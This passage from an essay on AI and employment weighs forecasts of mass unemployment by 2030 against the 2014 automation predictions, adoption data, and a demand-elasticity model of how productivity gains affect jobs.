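The two halves of the prediction also don't fit together well. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths, so half of those jobs is less than 3% of all jobs. If that half disappeared and nobody who lost a job found other work, unemployment would rise from 4% to about 7%. It could reach 10–20% only if a great many older people also hold "entry-level" jobs or experienced workers lose theirs too. Anthropic's researchers calculated that unemployment would reach 13% if every worker in the most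 exposed tenth lost their job.

Anthropic's economic model gives another way to check the prediction before 2030. Of its three scenarios, only the extreme one takes unemployment past 10%, and in that one AI does almost half of today's office and professional work, and the economy grows by 15% a year, far faster than the American economy has grown in any year since the Second World War. If growth is still ordinary in 2029, this route to 10% unemployment is closed. (There may be others, since Korinek and colleagues leave out the possibility that people who lose their jobs spend less and so cause further losses.)

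The claim about unemployment fails if the monthly rate stays below 10% through the end of May 2030. The claim about entry-level jobs fails if employment of young people in exposed jobs is then clearly more than half its May 2025 level. A recession could also push unemployment to 10% without AI, as one did in 2009, so before crediting Amodei one would want to see unemployment rise more among exposed workers than among others. Anthropic's researchers think they could detect a difference of about one percentage point.

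So far, the naive forecast that unemployment will stay about where it is has been more accurate than Amodei's. McCrory's prediction for July 2027 is essentially that naive forecast, so it will deserve little credit if it comes true, though we would learn much more if it failed.

### How far the comparison with 2014 holds

The record since 2014 gives reason to discount predictions of mass job loss. The boldest ones, such as CBRE's and Gartner's, were wrong by tens of millions of jobs, and much of the error came from counting jobs exposed to automation as jobs lost. People could easily repeat this mistake by reading the finding that AI can speed up 94% of computing tasks as a forecast that 94% of programmers will lose their jobs. Anthropic's own measure of how much people use AI for those tasks is about a third as high.

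The forecasts of 2014 failed for more than one reason, and not all of those reasons apply today. Truck and taxi drivers kept their jobs largely because self-driving vehicles took much longer than expected. But employers wanted more radiologists and warehouse workers even after technology arrived that could do part of their work.

The failed forecasts about drivers are no reason to discount current claims about office work, because the technology for office work arrived earlier than forecast. Frey and Osborne expected creative and social work to resist automation for decades, but language models now do a good deal of both. Of their three bottlenecks to automation, only the need to see and handle things in untidy places still holds back machines in most jobs.

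Most recent forecasts of AI progress have also been too low. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself had predicted that the best model would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

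Some forecasters now expect much more. In "Q3.5 Timelines Update", the AI Futures Project (November 2026) put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. The forecast rests mainly on an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at one company. But people who dismissed such forecasts in 2025 have since been mostly wrong about AI's capabilities.

Todd's results should therefore raise our confidence in what company leaders say AI will be able to do. They do not help us judge claims about employment, because none of the results above concerns jobs. The superforecasters may still be right to expect little change in unemployment, even though they did so badly on benchmarks, and a chief executive who has predicted capabilities well may be wrong about it.

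### Why people can underestimate AI and overestimate job losses

Several steps separate what AI can do from what happens to jobs, and a forecaster can be wrong at each one. The example below uses invented numbers to show how these errors can go in opposite directions.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI could do | 30% | 60% |
| Share of that work for which firms use AI | 60% | 15% |
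| Share of that use that replaces a person instead of helping one | 80% | 50% |
| Share of all work automated | 14.4% | 4.5% |

This forecaster expected AI to become half as capable as it did, yet predicted more than three times as much automation as occurred. Actual use is also low. Claude covers 33% of computing tasks, and far less in most other fields. In Denmark, about 40% of workers in exposed occupations had used a chatbot at work even where their employer did nothing to promote it, but only about 7% used one daily.

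Automating work also doesn't necessarily eliminate jobs. In the Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users spent the time they saved on other tasks at work, and some had new tasks, such as checking the chatbot's writing. Humlum and Vestergaard found that people who used chatbots were more likely to change occupation, and those who did saw their pay grow faster.

Employment in an occupation then depends on how much more customers buy when the work gets cheaper. Suppose AI makes each worker A times as productive and prices fall in proportion. Economists measure customers' response by the elasticity of demand, e, which is 1 if spending stays the same when the price falls. Employment then changes by a factor of A^(e−1). If productivity doubles, employment falls by 29% when e is 0.5, stays the same when e is 1, and rises by 41% when e is 1.5.

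This applies to Amodei's remark of May 2026. If AI does 90% of a job and each worker gets ten times as much done, employment holds steady only if customers want ten times as much of the work. They may want that much more software, but it is hard to imagine them wanting ten times as many tax returns. If the elasticity of demand were 0.5, about two thirds of the jobs would disappear. The same capability could therefore lead to more developers and far fewer tax preparers, and an exposure score doesn't show whether employment in a job will rise or fall.

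This calculation is reassuring only while people still do the part of the job that AI cannot. Once AI can do the whole job, extra demand creates work only for machines. McCrory is optimistic partly because Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation in O*NET. If the AI Futures Project is right, that could stop being true of most office jobs within a couple of years. Employment that had held up while AI went from 20% to 90% of the tasks might then fall quickly during the last 10%. We can't learn about that stage from the experience of 2014 to 2026, because no large occupation has reached it.

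For the same reason, the calm of the past three years is weak evidence about 2030. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so all three fit the data so far about equally well. Someone who gave the extreme scenario a 10% chance before seeing the 2026 employment figures should still give it about 10%. Mass unemployment by 2030 is possible but unlikely, because it would require very rapid change.

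Korinek expects the next year or two to show how fast AI's capabilities improve, how quickly firms adopt it and how much productivity rises, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). These are worth watching first, because the unemployment rate would change last. The warning sign in the payroll data would be rising dismissals of experienced staff in exposed jobs, but there was no such rise up to June 2026. Dismissals and resignations together have fallen since 2022 in every age group.
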